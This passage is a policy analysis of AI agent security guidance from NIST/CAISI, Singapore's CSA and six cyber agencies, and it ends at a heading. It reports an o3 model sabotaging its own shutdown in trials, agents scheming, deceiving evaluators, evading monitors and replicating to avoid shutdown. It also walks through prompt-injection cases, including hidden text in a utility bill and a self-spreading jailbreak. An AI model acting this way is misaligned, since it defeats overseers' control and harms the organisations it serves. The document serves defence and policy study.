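Wallsten and Lam count over 80 substantive comments. The comment numbers in their guide go above 530, which suggests that NIST also received hundreds of less substantive ones. They list about 70 organisations, mostly companies and trade associations, including the large AI developers, cloud and security firms, banks, telecoms groups and consultancies. The list has only a handful of university groups and one US regulator, the California Privacy Protection Agency.

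NIST summarized the comments in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (NIST AI 800-5; Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). Commenters widely agreed that agents bring new security threats and that worries about security hold back adoption. Neither finding is surprising, since CAISI had asked which threats are unique to agents, many respondents sell security products, and companies that use agents without worrying about security had little reason to respond.

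Respondents agreed that basic cyber security principles still apply to agents but need adapting. This agreement is more informative because respondents with a new product to sell might have preferred a new framework. Wallsten and Lam found that almost everyone, including Amazon, Microsoft and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, wanted NIST to extend its existing frameworks. Riggs and colleagues report similarly modest roles for government: advice on implementation, help with sharing information, and promotion of standards.

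Wallsten and Lam report that indirect prompt injection was the leading concern and that respondents did not trust models to resist it unaided. Two submissions cited research in which attackers who adapted to the defences got past them more than 90% of the time, which is in line with CAISI's 81% success rate against a model that had looked secure. Perplexity, CrowdStrike and others therefore called for at least one deterministic control outside the model, meaning an ordinary program that gives the same answer to the same input. For example, a payment service that accepts only accounts on a list of approved suppliers will reject the attacker's account, however persuasive the hidden text was.

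Respondents most often recommended combining least privilege, isolation and monitoring while the agent runs. Cognition AI, which makes the coding agent Devin, discussed isolation in detail. Many companies run agents in containers, sealed-off areas that share the kernel, or core, of the host computer's operating system. A flaw in the kernel may let malicious code escape. Cognition prefers virtual machines, which each have their own kernel.

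The comments also show how far practice lags behind these recommendations. Several respondents described standards for logging and monitoring as underdeveloped. Researchers at Princeton argued that critical infrastructure needs agents that are 99.9% to 99.999% reliable, which they say today's agents are not. For an agent that handles 1,000 tasks a day, that means between one failure a day and one every hundred days.

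Trade associations wanted all guidance to stay voluntary. Wallsten and Lam doubt this would make much practical difference, because courts may treat a NIST standard as the measure of reasonable care, insurers may write it into their criteria, and federal buyers may require it. They also warn that a company whose design becomes the standard gains a lasting advantage, because everyone else then has to build to it. Only one respondent, the app developers' association ACT, directly raised the effect on small firms. Wallsten and Lam's points are predictions, but they explain why so many companies described their own approach to a problem such as identity.

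### Where the submissions differ

The consensus in Wallsten and Lam's guide is largely an industry one. Their list omits the Future of Life Institute, Apollo Research, the Center for a New American Security and the computing research associations. All of these groups wrote about the request, and some of them consider a different danger to be the main one.

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, is closest to the industry view. In *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents*, Hayum, Egan and Withers (2026) argue that risk depends on how an agent is deployed, and that two agents on the same model can carry radically different risks. They name ten factors to check, including how many untrusted sources the agent reads, whether its memory persists, whether its actions are reversible and whether an attacker can rewrite its plan mid-task. A coding agent that only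 trusted staff can reach does well on most of these, while a customer service agent that reads the open web and incoming email does badly, even with a better model.

They also look further ahead than most companies did and expect "cyberautonomy", in which an agent survives on the internet with no human owner, earns money to pay for its hosting, copies itself and evades shutdown. They want CAISI to find out which capabilities would make this possible and to study agents on platforms such as OpenClaw, which lets people run agents continuously.

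In *NIST RFI Response*, Mallah (2026) of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from advanced AI, is more worried about the agent inside the company. He describes a "synthetic insider threat": an agent with legitimate access that pursues aims of its own. It collects data and credentials a little at a time and sets off no alarm, because each step is within its permissions. It also has no colleagues who might notice a change in its habits. Mallah argues that an agent skilled enough to navigate a complicated organisation can use the same skill to evade the organisation's monitoring.

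That argument is about agents' abilities and doesn't establish whether they would have such aims. On that question, Mallah cites experiments, including one by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 trials. The result shows that the behaviour is possible under test conditions, but not how often an agent doing office work would behave that way. The request was unlikely to elicit that figure.

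Mallah's case for human control is stronger because it doesn't depend on assumptions about agents' goals. A company may keep the right to switch off an agent but lose the ability to manage without it. If an agent processes invoices for three years and the staff who knew the work leave, switching it off also stops the payments. Mallah notes that industrial automation has eroded skills in this way before. He wants companies to keep checking that people can still take over, let permissions expire unless someone renews them, and require a person's approval for irreversible actions.

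Apollo Research tests AI models for deception, mainly scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. Its *NIST RFI* (2026), a summary of its recommendations, calls for research into models that recognise when they are being tested, more time and access for outside evaluators, and attention to agents that AI companies use internally to automate their own research. A consultation about products could easily overlook these internal agents, which may have access to a developer's most sensitive systems even if they are never sold.

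Apollo Research and Mallah both distrust tests that a model can recognise, and Mallah calls any evaluation invalid if it does not control for this. That is too strict for hijacking tests. An agent that obeys the attacker has revealed a weakness whether or not it took the situation for a test, so only good results become doubtful. Good results call for the same caution when the attacks are old, because CAISI found that old attacks produced deceptively low success rates.

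Apollo Research and Mallah disagree about how to supervise agents. Apollo Research recommends AI monitoring, in which one system watches another, because companies can implement it and the benefits may be large. Mallah accepts this only as a supplement, because an agent that can deceive people might also deceive the model that watches it. He would put deterministic controls first. Many companies would too, but their reason is concern about prompt injection. In practice an agent needs both. A fixed rule can block an email to an unknown address, but it can't detect whether a permitted email reveals a trade secret.

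Mallah also wants monitors to be able to shut down high-risk agents without waiting for a person, who may be too slow. A false alarm would then halt real work, and an attacker who learned what sets off the alarm could cause a shutdown on purpose.

Mallah thinks that checking agents one at a time misses dangers that arise in groups, and so do Hayum and colleagues. The latter cite an experiment called Agent Smith, in which researchers placed a jailbreak, in the form of a doctored image, in one agent's memory. It spread to every agent in a network of a million within 27 to 31 rounds of random one-to-one conversations. If each carrier can pass the image to only one partner per round, the number of carriers at most doubles each round, so reaching a million would take at least 20 rounds, and the experiment came fairly close to that limit. Hayum and colleagues concede that real networks are less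 uniform, which would slow the spread, but the defence can still hardly rely on a person noticing in time.

The computing research associations took yet another position. *Assessing Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence* (Mackoul, 2026) presents agent security as fundamentally different from earlier cyber security problems. The associations asked for security by design, research on guardrails and closer links between researchers and industry. If the problem is as new as they say, adapting the existing frameworks will leave gaps that only research can fill. The companies' answers partly support this, because the controls they trust most all operate outside the model and leave its weakness in place.

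### An identity for every agent

Most of NIST's published follow-up has been on identity and authentication, which it had treated as peripheral in the request. NIST had classed weak authentication as an ordinary software problem, but a large group of respondents, including Okta, Cloudflare and Ericsson, wanted agents to have their own identities. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains a widely used login standard, described a gap between what users and agents expect of identity systems and what those systems can do so far.

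The National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, a separate part of NIST, had already opened its own consultation on 5 February. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) propose a project to show how existing identity standards can work for agents. They cover three steps that every access system has to perform: identification establishes which agent is making a request, authentication proves that agent's identity, and authorisation decides what it may do.

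The quickest way to set up an agent that pays a company's suppliers is to give it an accounts clerk's login or a permanent key to the payment service, stored in a settings file. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post that draws on comments on the proposal, describes both practices as common. With a shared login, the payment log lists the agent's payments as the clerk's, and the company can't block a misbehaving agent without locking out the clerk. Anyone who obtains the key can use it from anywhere for everything the service offers.

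The better arrangement gives the agent its own name and credentials, linked to the clerk it works for. The SPIFFE standard can give the running program a cryptographic identity. Another standard, OAuth, can then give it a temporary pass, called a token, that covers invoice payments at one service and expires within minutes. With an addition known as DPoP, the agent must also prove that it holds a secret key tied to the token, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it. The log records both the agent and the clerk it acted for, and the company can cut off the agent's access without affecting the clerk's.

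This would prevent much ordinary theft, but it would not stop every hijacking. If an attacker sends a false invoice with a new bank account, the agent that pays it has a genuine identity and a valid token. Newer specifications allow a token to be limited to one transaction, such as a set amount to a set account. Such tokens help if someone already knows the correct account, as with a regular supplier, but are of little use when the invoice is the only source for it. A commenter on NIST's post made the general point that an agent can drift from what its owner meant to authorise even while every authorisation is valid.

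Booth and colleagues seem aware of this. They ask how to limit the damage after a prompt injection and propose recording where an agent's data came from, so that access rules can depend on the source. In the invoice case, the payment service could then require a second check because the bank details came from an external email.

They also ask how to apply least privilege to an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict. An administrator can list the files that a payroll program needs because its steps are fixed, but an agent asked to find out why costs rose last quarter might reasonably need almost anything. They also ask about permitted facts that together reveal a forbidden one. For example, an employee may be allowed to see each team's average salary and list of members. If the employee is on a team of two, an agent can combine this information with the employee's own salary to reveal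 the colleague's exact pay, even though it had permission to read every figure it used.

Many respondents recommended that a person approve actions with serious consequences. Docusign, for instance, described an agent that renews a $1 million contract without a checkpoint. NIST warns against asking for approval too often. An agent that keeps asking trains its user to approve out of habit, which attackers already exploit by bombarding people with login prompts until someone taps "accept". Mallah's plan to reserve approvals for actions that are irreversible or reach outside the organisation would reduce the number of prompts, if the software can identify those actions.

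Booth and colleagues plan to limit the project to agents inside organisations, with three possible demonstrations: office work, security analysis and software development. This makes the work feasible, since a company can register its own agents but not a stranger's. They leave outside agents from untrusted sources for later, which postpones the harder case of a shop or bank deciding whether a visitor is a customer, a customer's agent or an impostor's agent. NIST admits in its blog post that consumer uses are more difficult, particularly when people share their passwords with agents.

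The proposal drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the programme entry for a talk on 10 November. The same entry still describes the demonstration project as "planned". The project is intended to produce a practice guide based on a working example that NIST builds in its laboratory from commercial technology. In the meantime, companies have the August blog post, which identifies practices they should stop and standards they can already use. A second post, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), followed on 27 October.

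### Agents from different companies, and controls for federal systems

In February 2026 CAISI also started an AI Agent Standards Initiative to encourage common standards so that agents can work securely across different companies' systems. Such standards are needed, for example, when a buyer's agent negotiates with a seller's agent. Hayum and colleagues examined Agent2Agent, a Google protocol for this kind of exchange. It prevents others from reading or altering the messages between the agents. But it doesn't verify anything about the agent at the other end, such as which company built it, which model it runs on or how its scaffold works, so a hijacked seller's agent would pass every check.

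Hayum and colleagues recommend open standards for verifying at least an agent's identity, so that a buyer can judge the other agent by its developer's reputation. They think it may be very difficult to prove that an agent has not been hijacked. Standards for identifying who is responsible for an agent can therefore come sooner than standards for deciding whether to trust what it sends.

Federal agencies and many companies choose their security measures from a NIST catalogue called SP 800-53, which predates AI agents. A control overlay selects measures from the catalogue for one kind of system and explains how to apply them. NIST proposed overlays for AI systems in August 2025, with separate ones for single agents and for systems of several agents. Respondents to CAISI's request were still asking for agent-specific overlays in March 2026.

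The catalogue's rule on least privilege is one that an overlay has to make more specific. For a single agent that sorts a department's email, the overlay would need to state that the limits apply to each tool, so that the agent can read and label messages but can't send or delete them. In a system with several agents, a coordinating agent might have access to email, personnel files and payments because it assigns work in all three areas. If it passes its full access to a sub-agent that only reads email, an attacker can get access to payments through one hostile message. An overlay for multi-agent systems would have to require that access shrinks each time one agent delegates to another. The catalogue's general rule implies this, but an auditor needs a specific requirement to check.

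### Incidents and the names of attacks

Anthropic and Microsoft both told CAISI in their comments that the existing federal definitions of a security incident don't fit an authorised agent that causes harm. US law on federal information security defines an incident partly as something that endangers data or systems "without lawful authority". If an agent with permission to delete old records mistakenly deletes current ones, an official could argue that nobody exceeded their authority and that there is nothing to report.

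NIST held a workshop on incident management on 14 May 2026 with more than 400 participants. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin of 2 November, announces the resulting report. The workshop covered attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions, a wider scope than that of CAISI's request. Future work includes updating NIST's guidelines on responding to incidents and clarifying the duties of developers, deployers and users. The comments on CAISI's request may have helped prompt the workshop, but NIST traces it to the president's AI Action Plan of July 2025.

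In October, NIST, NSA and CISA filled part of the gap with a definition covering agents that take significant actions nobody told them to take. It applies to voluntary practices aimed mainly at organisations that train or test highly capable agents, so the update is still needed for cases such as an office email agent deleting the wrong records.

NIST is also revising its vocabulary of attacks. CAISI's request had referred respondents to a 2025 NIST report that classifies attacks on machine-learning systems in general. On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor, SP 2400-102, which concentrates on agents and adds an index of attacks on them. The draft sorts attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage at which they occur, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. NIST is accepting comments until 18 December.

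A classification built around attackers easily covers prompt injection, poisoned data and planted backdoors, but it has no obvious place for another risk CAISI had listed with them in January, that an uncompromised model might delete a database to pass a test.

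## Singapore's addendum on securing agentic AI

Singapore's method can cover that risk because it starts with the agent and its abilities rather than with the attacker. If an agent can delete a database, the owner has to consider deletion, whatever might cause it.

*Securing Agentic AI*, CSA Singapore's addendum to its existing AI security guidelines, sets out a method for securing AI agents. An organisation maps how its agent works, rates the agent's autonomy, traces untrusted data through the system and lists what the agent can do. It then chooses security measures and assesses the remaining risk. Most of these ideas existed before, but the addendum puts them in an order that a security team can follow.

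### Status and scope

CSA Singapore (2025) released the draft on 22 October 2025, during the country's annual cyber security conference, and took comments until the end of the year. The final version followed on 17 June 2026. Both versions are for "system owners", meaning the organisations responsible for an AI system. They supplement two documents from October 2024, one setting out security principles for AI systems in general and the other suggesting practical measures. The addendum covers only the guidance specific to agents, so companies need the earlier documents for the rest.

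The addendum is voluntary. In its *Response to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) Public Consultation* (2025), the American Chamber of Commerce in Singapore (AmChamSG), which represents nearly 650 companies, welcomed the explicit statement that the addendum is informational and not mandatory.

The addendum also covers only cyber security. It applies if a bank's agent turns away honest customers because a competitor has tampered with the agent's data, but not if the agent does so because its model is biased.

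### Mapping the workflow and rating autonomy

The owner begins with a diagram showing where data enters, when the software calls a model, which tools the model can use and where results go. CSA Singapore wants the diagram to show where an attacker could exploit a weakness. Many of an agent's connections are easy to overlook. A team that thinks of its agent as an invoice reader may forget that it also reads the supplier's website or keeps notes between sessions.

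The owner then uses a scale from the chip company NVIDIA to rate the system's autonomy from 0 to 3, based on who decides what happens next.

| Level | NVIDIA's name | Who decides the next step | Example at a bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Inference API | Nobody, since one request produces one answer | The model summarises an application form |
| 1 | Deterministic system | The programmer, in advance | The model reads the form, then the passport, then writes a report, always in that order |
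| 2 | Weakly autonomous system | The model, at points the programmer has fixed | After reading the passport, the model decides whether to request another document |
| 3 | Fully autonomous system | The model, throughout | The model plans the whole check, picks its tools and decides when it has finished |

The lowest two levels would not count as agents under CAISI's definition, which requires the model to choose its own actions. Including them on the scale is still useful because a less autonomous system may be enough for the job. If it is, moving the job down a level may improve security more than any safeguard the owner could add later.

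Autonomy matters for security mainly because it multiplies the paths that data can take. A level 1 system has one path, and a level 2 system with three yes-or-no decisions has at most eight, so an engineer can check them all. A level 3 agent that has eight tools and takes ten steps could use them in 8^10 different sequences, which is more than a billion. Nobody can check those one by one, so the owner needs rules that hold whatever the agent does.

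A system's level of autonomy doesn't indicate how much damage it could do, so an owner who ranks systems by autonomy alone can misjudge which is riskier. A level 1 program that pays invoices can lose a company a lot of money, while a level 3 agent that sorts holiday photographs can't do much harm if it has no other access.

### Following tainted data

Taint tracing means following untrusted data through a workflow and treating everything it touches as untrusted. Programmers have used the technique for decades. The programming language Perl, for example, has a mode that marks any text from outside the program and blocks its use in certain dangerous commands until the program has checked it.

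To apply this to an agent, the owner marks every source that an outsider could influence, then follows the arrows on the diagram from those sources to find where the marked data can affect a sensitive action. Those places need a check. CSA Singapore took both this technique and the autonomy scale from NVIDIA, and the two fit together because the number of arrows depends on the level of autonomy.

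Ordinary software that handles a customer's name and a price can label only the name as tainted. A language model mixes everything in its input, so any part of its output may depend on any part of the input. Once a stranger's email has entered the input, the owner has to treat everything the model produces from that input as tainted, including its next tool call and any note it stores in memory. At level 3, this makes tracing quick but imprecise, because almost everything after the first untrusted document is suspect.

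Removing the taint requires a check that doesn't rely on the model that read the document. For example, a separate model with no tools can extract an applicant's date of birth, and ordinary software can reject any answer that isn't a date. Even if hidden text takes over the separate model, the main agent can only receive a date, which can't contain an instruction to email out the customer database.

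The date can still be false. "Tainted" covers both data that may contain instructions and data that may be untrue. Forcing data into a strict format deals only with the instructions, so a bank also needs to compare the date with an independent record.

AmChamSG liked taint tracing but asked which mechanisms CSA Singapore recommended for finding tainted flows, which controls companies should use to follow those flows through the life of a system, and how to avoid building new, resource-intensive systems for the purpose. An engineer can trace flows on a diagram during design in a few hours, but tracing them while the agent runs requires software that attaches labels to data and carries them through every tool, database and memory store, and few companies have such software.

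AmChamSG also wanted help defining trust, which varies between industries and companies. It suggested that CSA Singapore draw on existing data protection guidelines, for example by recommending that companies classify their data, or use an existing trust framework. Classification could mislead companies that rely on it for taint tracing, because it usually sorts data by secrecy, while taint tracing depends on who could have written the data. For example, a confidential job application and a public web page would be classified very differently, even though strangers wrote both.

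### Capabilities, threats and controls

Tracing shows whether an attacker can reach the agent. To find out what the attacker would gain, the owner lists the agent's capabilities, using three groups that come from GovTech, the agency that builds digital services for Singapore's government:

- **Cognitive** capabilities include planning, choosing tools and delegating work to other agents.
- **Interaction** capabilities let the agent deal with the outside world, for example by writing to customers, searching the internet or making transactions.
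- **Operational** capabilities let it run code, change files and data, or manage other systems.

Sorting agents by capability separates programs that a product label would group together. A "coding assistant" may be a program that suggests the next line of code or one that can install software on a live server, but only the second has the capability to run code. The list of capabilities also changes when someone gives the agent a new tool, so the owner can see that the assessment needs repeating.

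The owner then considers what could go wrong with each capability, using fifteen threats from the security community OWASP as a guide, and chooses from 21 controls. A control is any measure that reduces risk, from a permission setting to a staff procedure. The addendum arranges the controls by stage of the system's life, so that each appears when somebody can act on it. In the draft, supply chain security (2.1) and limits on the agent's agency (2.7) come before measures for securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools (3.3). Continuous monitoring and logging (4.3) come after those.

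CrowdStrike's *Request for Comment Response* (2025) describes the monitoring control. The draft recommends sending the agent's calls through a central gateway, which is software between the agent and its tools. The gateway passes its logs to the company's security team, who can cut off the agent's access if something looks wrong. The gateway can also block a call after the model has generated it.

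### A client onboarding agent

The addendum applies its method to several use cases, including coding assistants, fraud detection and client onboarding, in which a bank checks and accepts a new customer. Onboarding is a good test of the method because it involves handling documents from strangers. The bank below is invented, but its problems are typical of onboarding systems.

A small company applies for an account by filling in a form and uploading its director's passport, its registration papers and a utility bill as proof of address. The agent reads these, looks the company up in an official register, checks names against sanctions lists and searches the web for bad news about the owners. It gives the company a risk rating and either opens the account or passes the case to an employee. It can also email the applicant to ask for missing papers. The model decides which searches to run and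 when to stop, so the system is at level 3.

Tracing starts with the sources:

| Source | Could an outsider influence it? |
|---|---|
| Form, uploaded documents and emailed replies | Yes, the applicant supplies them |
| Web search results | Yes, the applicant may own some of the sites |
| Official company register | Partly, since companies file much of their own information |
| Sanctions lists | No, if the bank gets them directly from the government |
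| The bank's rules for rating risk | No, unless the agent can edit them |

Companies choose their own names, so an attacker can put text in the company register, which many people would mark as trusted because a government runs it. In 2016, someone registered a British company whose name was a command for deleting a database table. An attacker could as easily try a name that gives instructions to a language model.

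Suppose the utility bill contains white text on a white background, which says that staff have already cleared the applicant and that the agent should set the rating to low and skip the web search. Once the model has read the bill, its rating, its choice of searches and its emails are all tainted. Because the agent can open accounts, the attacker may get one that the bank would have refused. The agent can also write emails, so if it has access to other customers' files, the hidden text might include an instruction to send those too.

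Limiting what the agent can do is the most useful control here. The agent doesn't need to read existing customers' files to rate a new applicant, so the bank can remove that access. The bank also has to restrict the content of the agent's emails, for example by having it choose from standard letters that ask for specific documents. The usual advice to restrict email to approved addresses doesn't help much, because the attacker is the applicant and his address is the approved one.

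The agent also shouldn't be able to open an account just by reporting that the checks are complete. The bank can have an ordinary program run the sanctions check, confirm that the web search took place, and refuse to open the account otherwise.

Other controls address other routes of attack. Supply chain security applies if an outside firm supplies the software that reads passports. If the agent reaches the company register through an MCP server, the bank should connect only to a server it has approved. Monitoring may reveal an attack in progress, for instance when several applications in one morning receive low ratings after unusually few searches.

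The remaining option is human review. With 200 applications a day and five minutes for each, reviewing all of them would take nearly 17 hours, the full working day of at least two employees. The bank might review only the applications that the agent rates as risky, but a hijacked agent would give the attacker's application a low rating, and nobody would review it. Something other than the agent therefore has to choose some of the cases. If the bank reviews a random 10% of all applications as well as those rated risky, the daily work falls to 100 minutes plus the time spent on the risky cases. A single bad application then has a 10% chance of being sampled, and a gang that submits ten has a 65% chance that at least one is sampled.

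The bank still has to judge what risk remains. A good forgery with no hidden text will pass every control aimed at prompt injection, because it contains no instructions for the agent. Forgeries posed this risk when clerks read them too. An employee who has approved a hundred clean applications may also approve the next one without checking it carefully. The bank has to decide whether to accept these risks, add more checks or leave account opening to employees.

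### Borrowed parts

The addendum takes most of its main concepts from other organizations, and each reflects its original purpose. NVIDIA's scale helps engineers see how complicated a workflow has become, so it measures paths and covers little about harm. GovTech's capabilities address harm, since they came out of an effort to govern agents across many government teams with very different projects. OWASP's threats add terms that security staff may already know.

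CSA Singapore probably also borrowed from Google. The addendum pairs "rogue actions" with "sensitive data disclosure", and Google's 2025 paper on secure agents lists the same two as the main risks. The wording is the only evidence, but "rogue actions" is not a standard security term, so the match is unlikely to be a coincidence.

Borrowing made sense for the agency because the technology was changing every few months. Companies can use the addendum alongside frameworks they already follow, and CrowdStrike, a large American security company, praised it for this. The drawback is that its lists of 15 threats and 21 controls don't show which threats actually occur, or whether memory poisoning deserves more of a company's budget than a badly secured tool.

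### What the commenters wanted

AmChamSG and CrowdStrike both supported the draft but wanted it to be more specific. AmChamSG was glad that the addendum imposed no obligations and warned against "overly prescriptive mandates", but it also asked CSA Singapore to explain which mechanisms to use and how much oversight is enough. These positions are compatible if the details are only advice. However, detailed advice from a national agency tends to become what auditors expect, as Wallsten and Lam predicted for voluntary standards in the US.

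AmChamSG's best question was about the threat OWASP calls "Overwhelming Human in the Loop", in which an agent produces more decisions than a person can properly review. The draft set the goal of "ensuring adequate human oversight", and AmChamSG asked what "adequate" means when a decision can't be reversed, and how people can oversee agents that act much faster than they do. No single review rate would suit every agent. The onboarding bank could set its rate by deciding how many bad accounts it could tolerate, but an agent that wires money abroad may need approval for every payment. Better guidance would explain how to calculate the amount of review an agent needs.

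AmChamSG also proposed regular penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into a system, especially after changes to the application. Regular testing would suit agents because a new model version can change an agent's behaviour even when the company has left everything else alone. It also asked for a reference to ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, and for guidance on protecting personal data that builds on existing certifications.

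CrowdStrike asked for examples of what a log of an agent's activity should contain. It suggested recording which agent used which tool, through which connection, at what level of autonomy and with whose approval. For the onboarding bank, such a log would show that the agent opened an account without a web search, but not that it had just read a suspicious utility bill. To investigate a hijacking, a security team also needs to know what the model read before it acted, and taint tracing depends on the same information. The identity project at NIST's cybersecurity centre has proposed recording the origin of data for a similar reason.

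CrowdStrike also suggested splitting the controls into a baseline for everyone and an "enhanced" tier for systems with more autonomy and impact. This would help smaller companies, which are unlikely to work through all 21 controls for a simple agent, such as one that books meeting rooms. CrowdStrike was right to include impact, because tiers based on autonomy alone would have put the invoice program below the photograph sorter despite its greater impact. It also wanted a reference architecture, a sample design that companies could copy, for agents with risky capabilities such as internet access, business transactions or managing other systems.

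Some of CrowdStrike's other suggestions would have helped its own business. It asked CSA Singapore to mention "AI Detection and Response" products as an important new type of security tool, and to recognise that unified stores of security data make agents easier to secure. CrowdStrike sells a platform built on such data. The same submission advised the agency to keep its core guidance neutral between products. The argument for unified data has some merit, because an investigator can search one log faster than six, but a company can combine its logs without buying a particular kind of platform.

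CrowdStrike also wanted the addendum to promote the use of agents for defence. It recommended "human-led" security centres in which specialised agents investigate alerts under analysts' command, and argued that narrow agents are easier to test and constrain than general ones with broad access. This advice is sound, and it is especially important for defensive agents. An agent that analyses malware and suspicious emails constantly reads text that attackers wrote, and it can often disconnect computers or close accounts. Under the addendum's method, nearly all of its input is tainted and its capabilities are among the most dangerous.

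The comments' influence is hard to judge. CSA Singapore's announcement of the final version describes the addendum in almost the same words as the October press release, with the same two-part structure and examples of use cases, so the basic design didn't change during the consultation. The announcement thanks partners in industry, government and other countries, but it doesn't list changes or respond to suggestions, so a company whose suggestion is missing from the final text can't know whether the agency considered it wrong, impractical or outside the addendum's scope. NIST, by contrast, published a summary of what its respondents had said.

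### Agents that another company hosts

The method works best for an organisation that built its own agent. Many organisations instead rent one as an online service (software as a service, or SaaS), and the vendor may not disclose the developer's instructions, the number of models involved, the tools they call or how the agent's memory works. Without these details, the customer can't draw the full workflow diagram needed to trace tainted data through the agent.

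According to CrowdStrike's summary, the draft acknowledges that deep taint tracing and internal threat modelling may be impractical for some of these services. Customers can use the framework to ask vendors better questions, have people attack the service to find weaknesses, and pass the remaining risks to senior staff for formal acceptance.

A large bank can insist on answers from a vendor, but a shop with five employees will probably get only marketing material. Testing a hosted agent may require the vendor's permission, and the results can become outdated as soon as the vendor changes the model. Formally accepting a risk makes it clear who made the decision, which is useful after an incident, but the manager who signs may be accepting a risk that nobody has been able to estimate.

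Customers can still do a cruder form of taint tracing by assuming that once untrusted data enters the service, everything that comes out is tainted. A company that uses a hosted agent to read supplier emails would then let it draft changes to payment details but not enter them in the accounts. This protects the systems that the company controls, but not the data that the agent already holds on the vendor's side, where a hijacked agent might reach other files or send them elsewhere.

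CrowdStrike asked CSA Singapore for a short checklist of what to expect from vendors of hosted agents, with examples of controls that are mainly the vendor's or the customer's job. It named four areas that needed such examples: supply chain security, limits on agency, securing MCP and continuous monitoring. Responsibility for monitoring is hard to guess because it depends on logs of what the model read and which tools it called, which only the vendor can record, and on knowledge that only the customer has, such as that its accounts department never changes bank details on a Sunday. If the vendor doesn't share its logs, neither side can spot a suspicious change. A published checklist would help small customers most, because they could demand the same terms as everyone else without having to know what to ask for.

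In a separate discussion paper, CSA Singapore and FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, say that responsibility for securing agents is shared by developers, vendors, companies, users, regulators and researchers. They consider conventional controls necessary but not sufficient, and identify open problems that need more investment. Sharing responsibility among so many parties is realistic, but each can easily assume that another is handling a given risk. The division of work that CrowdStrike requested would make that assumption harder to make.

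Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* covers the wider management of agents, including hosted ones. The Infocomm Media Development Authority, which regulates telecoms and media, published it in January 2026. According to Mondaq's *Singapore's Framework for Agentic AI Systems*, it applies to any organisation that deploys agents, whether built in-house or by others. Under the framework, organisations should limit risks from the outset, make people meaningfully accountable, put technical controls in place and enable users to act responsibly. The authority updated it on 20 May to cover agents in warehouses, delivery networks and public spaces, according to Blockport's *Singapore tightens agentic AI guidance for physical systems*. The framework and the addendum overlap on matters such as least privilege and human approval, but they suit different people in a company. Managers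 can use the framework to decide whether an agent should open bank accounts at all and who answers for its mistakes, while engineers can use the addendum to identify where an attack might enter, such as through a utility bill.

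## The joint guidance of six cyber agencies, May 2026

ASD's ACSC and five partner agencies released *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* nearly seven weeks before CSA Singapore published its final addendum. The joint guidance is more of a catalogue than Singapore's addendum, which is a procedure. It covers five categories of risk and recommends more than 100 practices. A summary by the law firm Mayer Brown, *Multi-Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026), identifies it as the first cyber security guidance on agents from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US. Another law firm's summary, Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance*, places it third in a series of Five Eyes guides on AI, after guides on secure development in 2023 and secure deployment in 2024.

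The agencies wrote the guidance for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and industry. They illustrate the risks with invented scenarios, name no real incidents and give no figures for how often attacks occur or succeed, so a company can't learn from it how likely each risk is. But the scenarios are detailed enough for a reader to check whether the recommended practices would have prevented the harm.

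### Five categories of risk

The six agencies begin with privilege, because an agent's access determines how much harm it can do. Organisations often grant too much access at the start and overlook the problem afterwards. An attacker can also steal an agent's identity, most easily when its key never changes or several agents share a key. Software that looks for unusual behaviour may not detect the theft, because the attacker acts under a trusted name. The main example, covered next, is an agent that approves purchases.

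Design and configuration risks come from decisions people make while setting up the system. In the agencies' example, a company's agent sorts customer support tickets and looks up account details. The company adds a scheduling tool from an outside supplier without properly reviewing what the tool can access, and the system checks permissions only at start-up. An attacker who breaks into the scheduling tool can make the agent use sensitive account functions, because the system still relies on the approval it stored at start-up. The agent is poorly isolated from the agents that handle billing and refunds, so the attacker moves on to those.

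The agencies' behaviour category covers several ways an agent can act unexpectedly or harmfully. It may misread its goal or find a shortcut that defeats the purpose. It may deceive people, for instance by behaving better during an evaluation or by concealing a vulnerability it has found. It may have abilities that its designers did not foresee, or an attacker may manipulate it. In the scenario for this category, an agent that installs software updates can write to every part of a company's computers. When a malicious insider asks it to apply a security patch and also "clean up the firewall logs", the agent does both. These logs record network traffic, and an investigator would need them.

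That is an odd example of bad behaviour, because the agent did what it was asked to do. The fault was that nobody had limited the agent's access or checked whether this employee was allowed to delete logs. This is a confused deputy problem, which the agencies discuss under privilege. Their other example, the agent that switches off security updates to maximise uptime, fits the category much better.

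Structural risks arise from the connections between agents, tools and the outside world. The agencies give a hypothetical example in which agents for planning, retrieving information and carrying out tasks delegate work to one another. A small flaw in coordination makes them repeatedly replan and hand over vague subtasks until the traffic strains the system. Some steps fail, and agents fill the gaps with invented results that other agents accept as true. One agent then picks a malicious or badly configured tool, and harmful instructions in the tool's output compromise another agent and expose confidential documents. An attacker can also deliberately overload a system with a sponge attack, which uses inputs that consume as much computing power as possible.

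Accountability risks concern what happens after something goes wrong. If several agents together approve a mistaken payment, for example, the company struggles to establish which agent or design choice caused the error, because each agent made a small part of the decision and left only a fragment of the record. Replaying the task may not help, because an agent can act differently on an identical prompt. Logging everything produces enormous logs with few useful lines, because they include long chains of reasoning and repeated context.

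The categories overlap a great deal. Outside tools appear under both design and structure, and misplaced trust between agents appears under both privilege and structure. Accountability is mostly a consequence of the other problems rather than a separate way for an agent to fail. The overlap does little harm in a checklist, where it adds only a few minutes of reading, but it would be a nuisance in an incident register because two analysts could easily file the same theft under different categories.

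### The procurement agent

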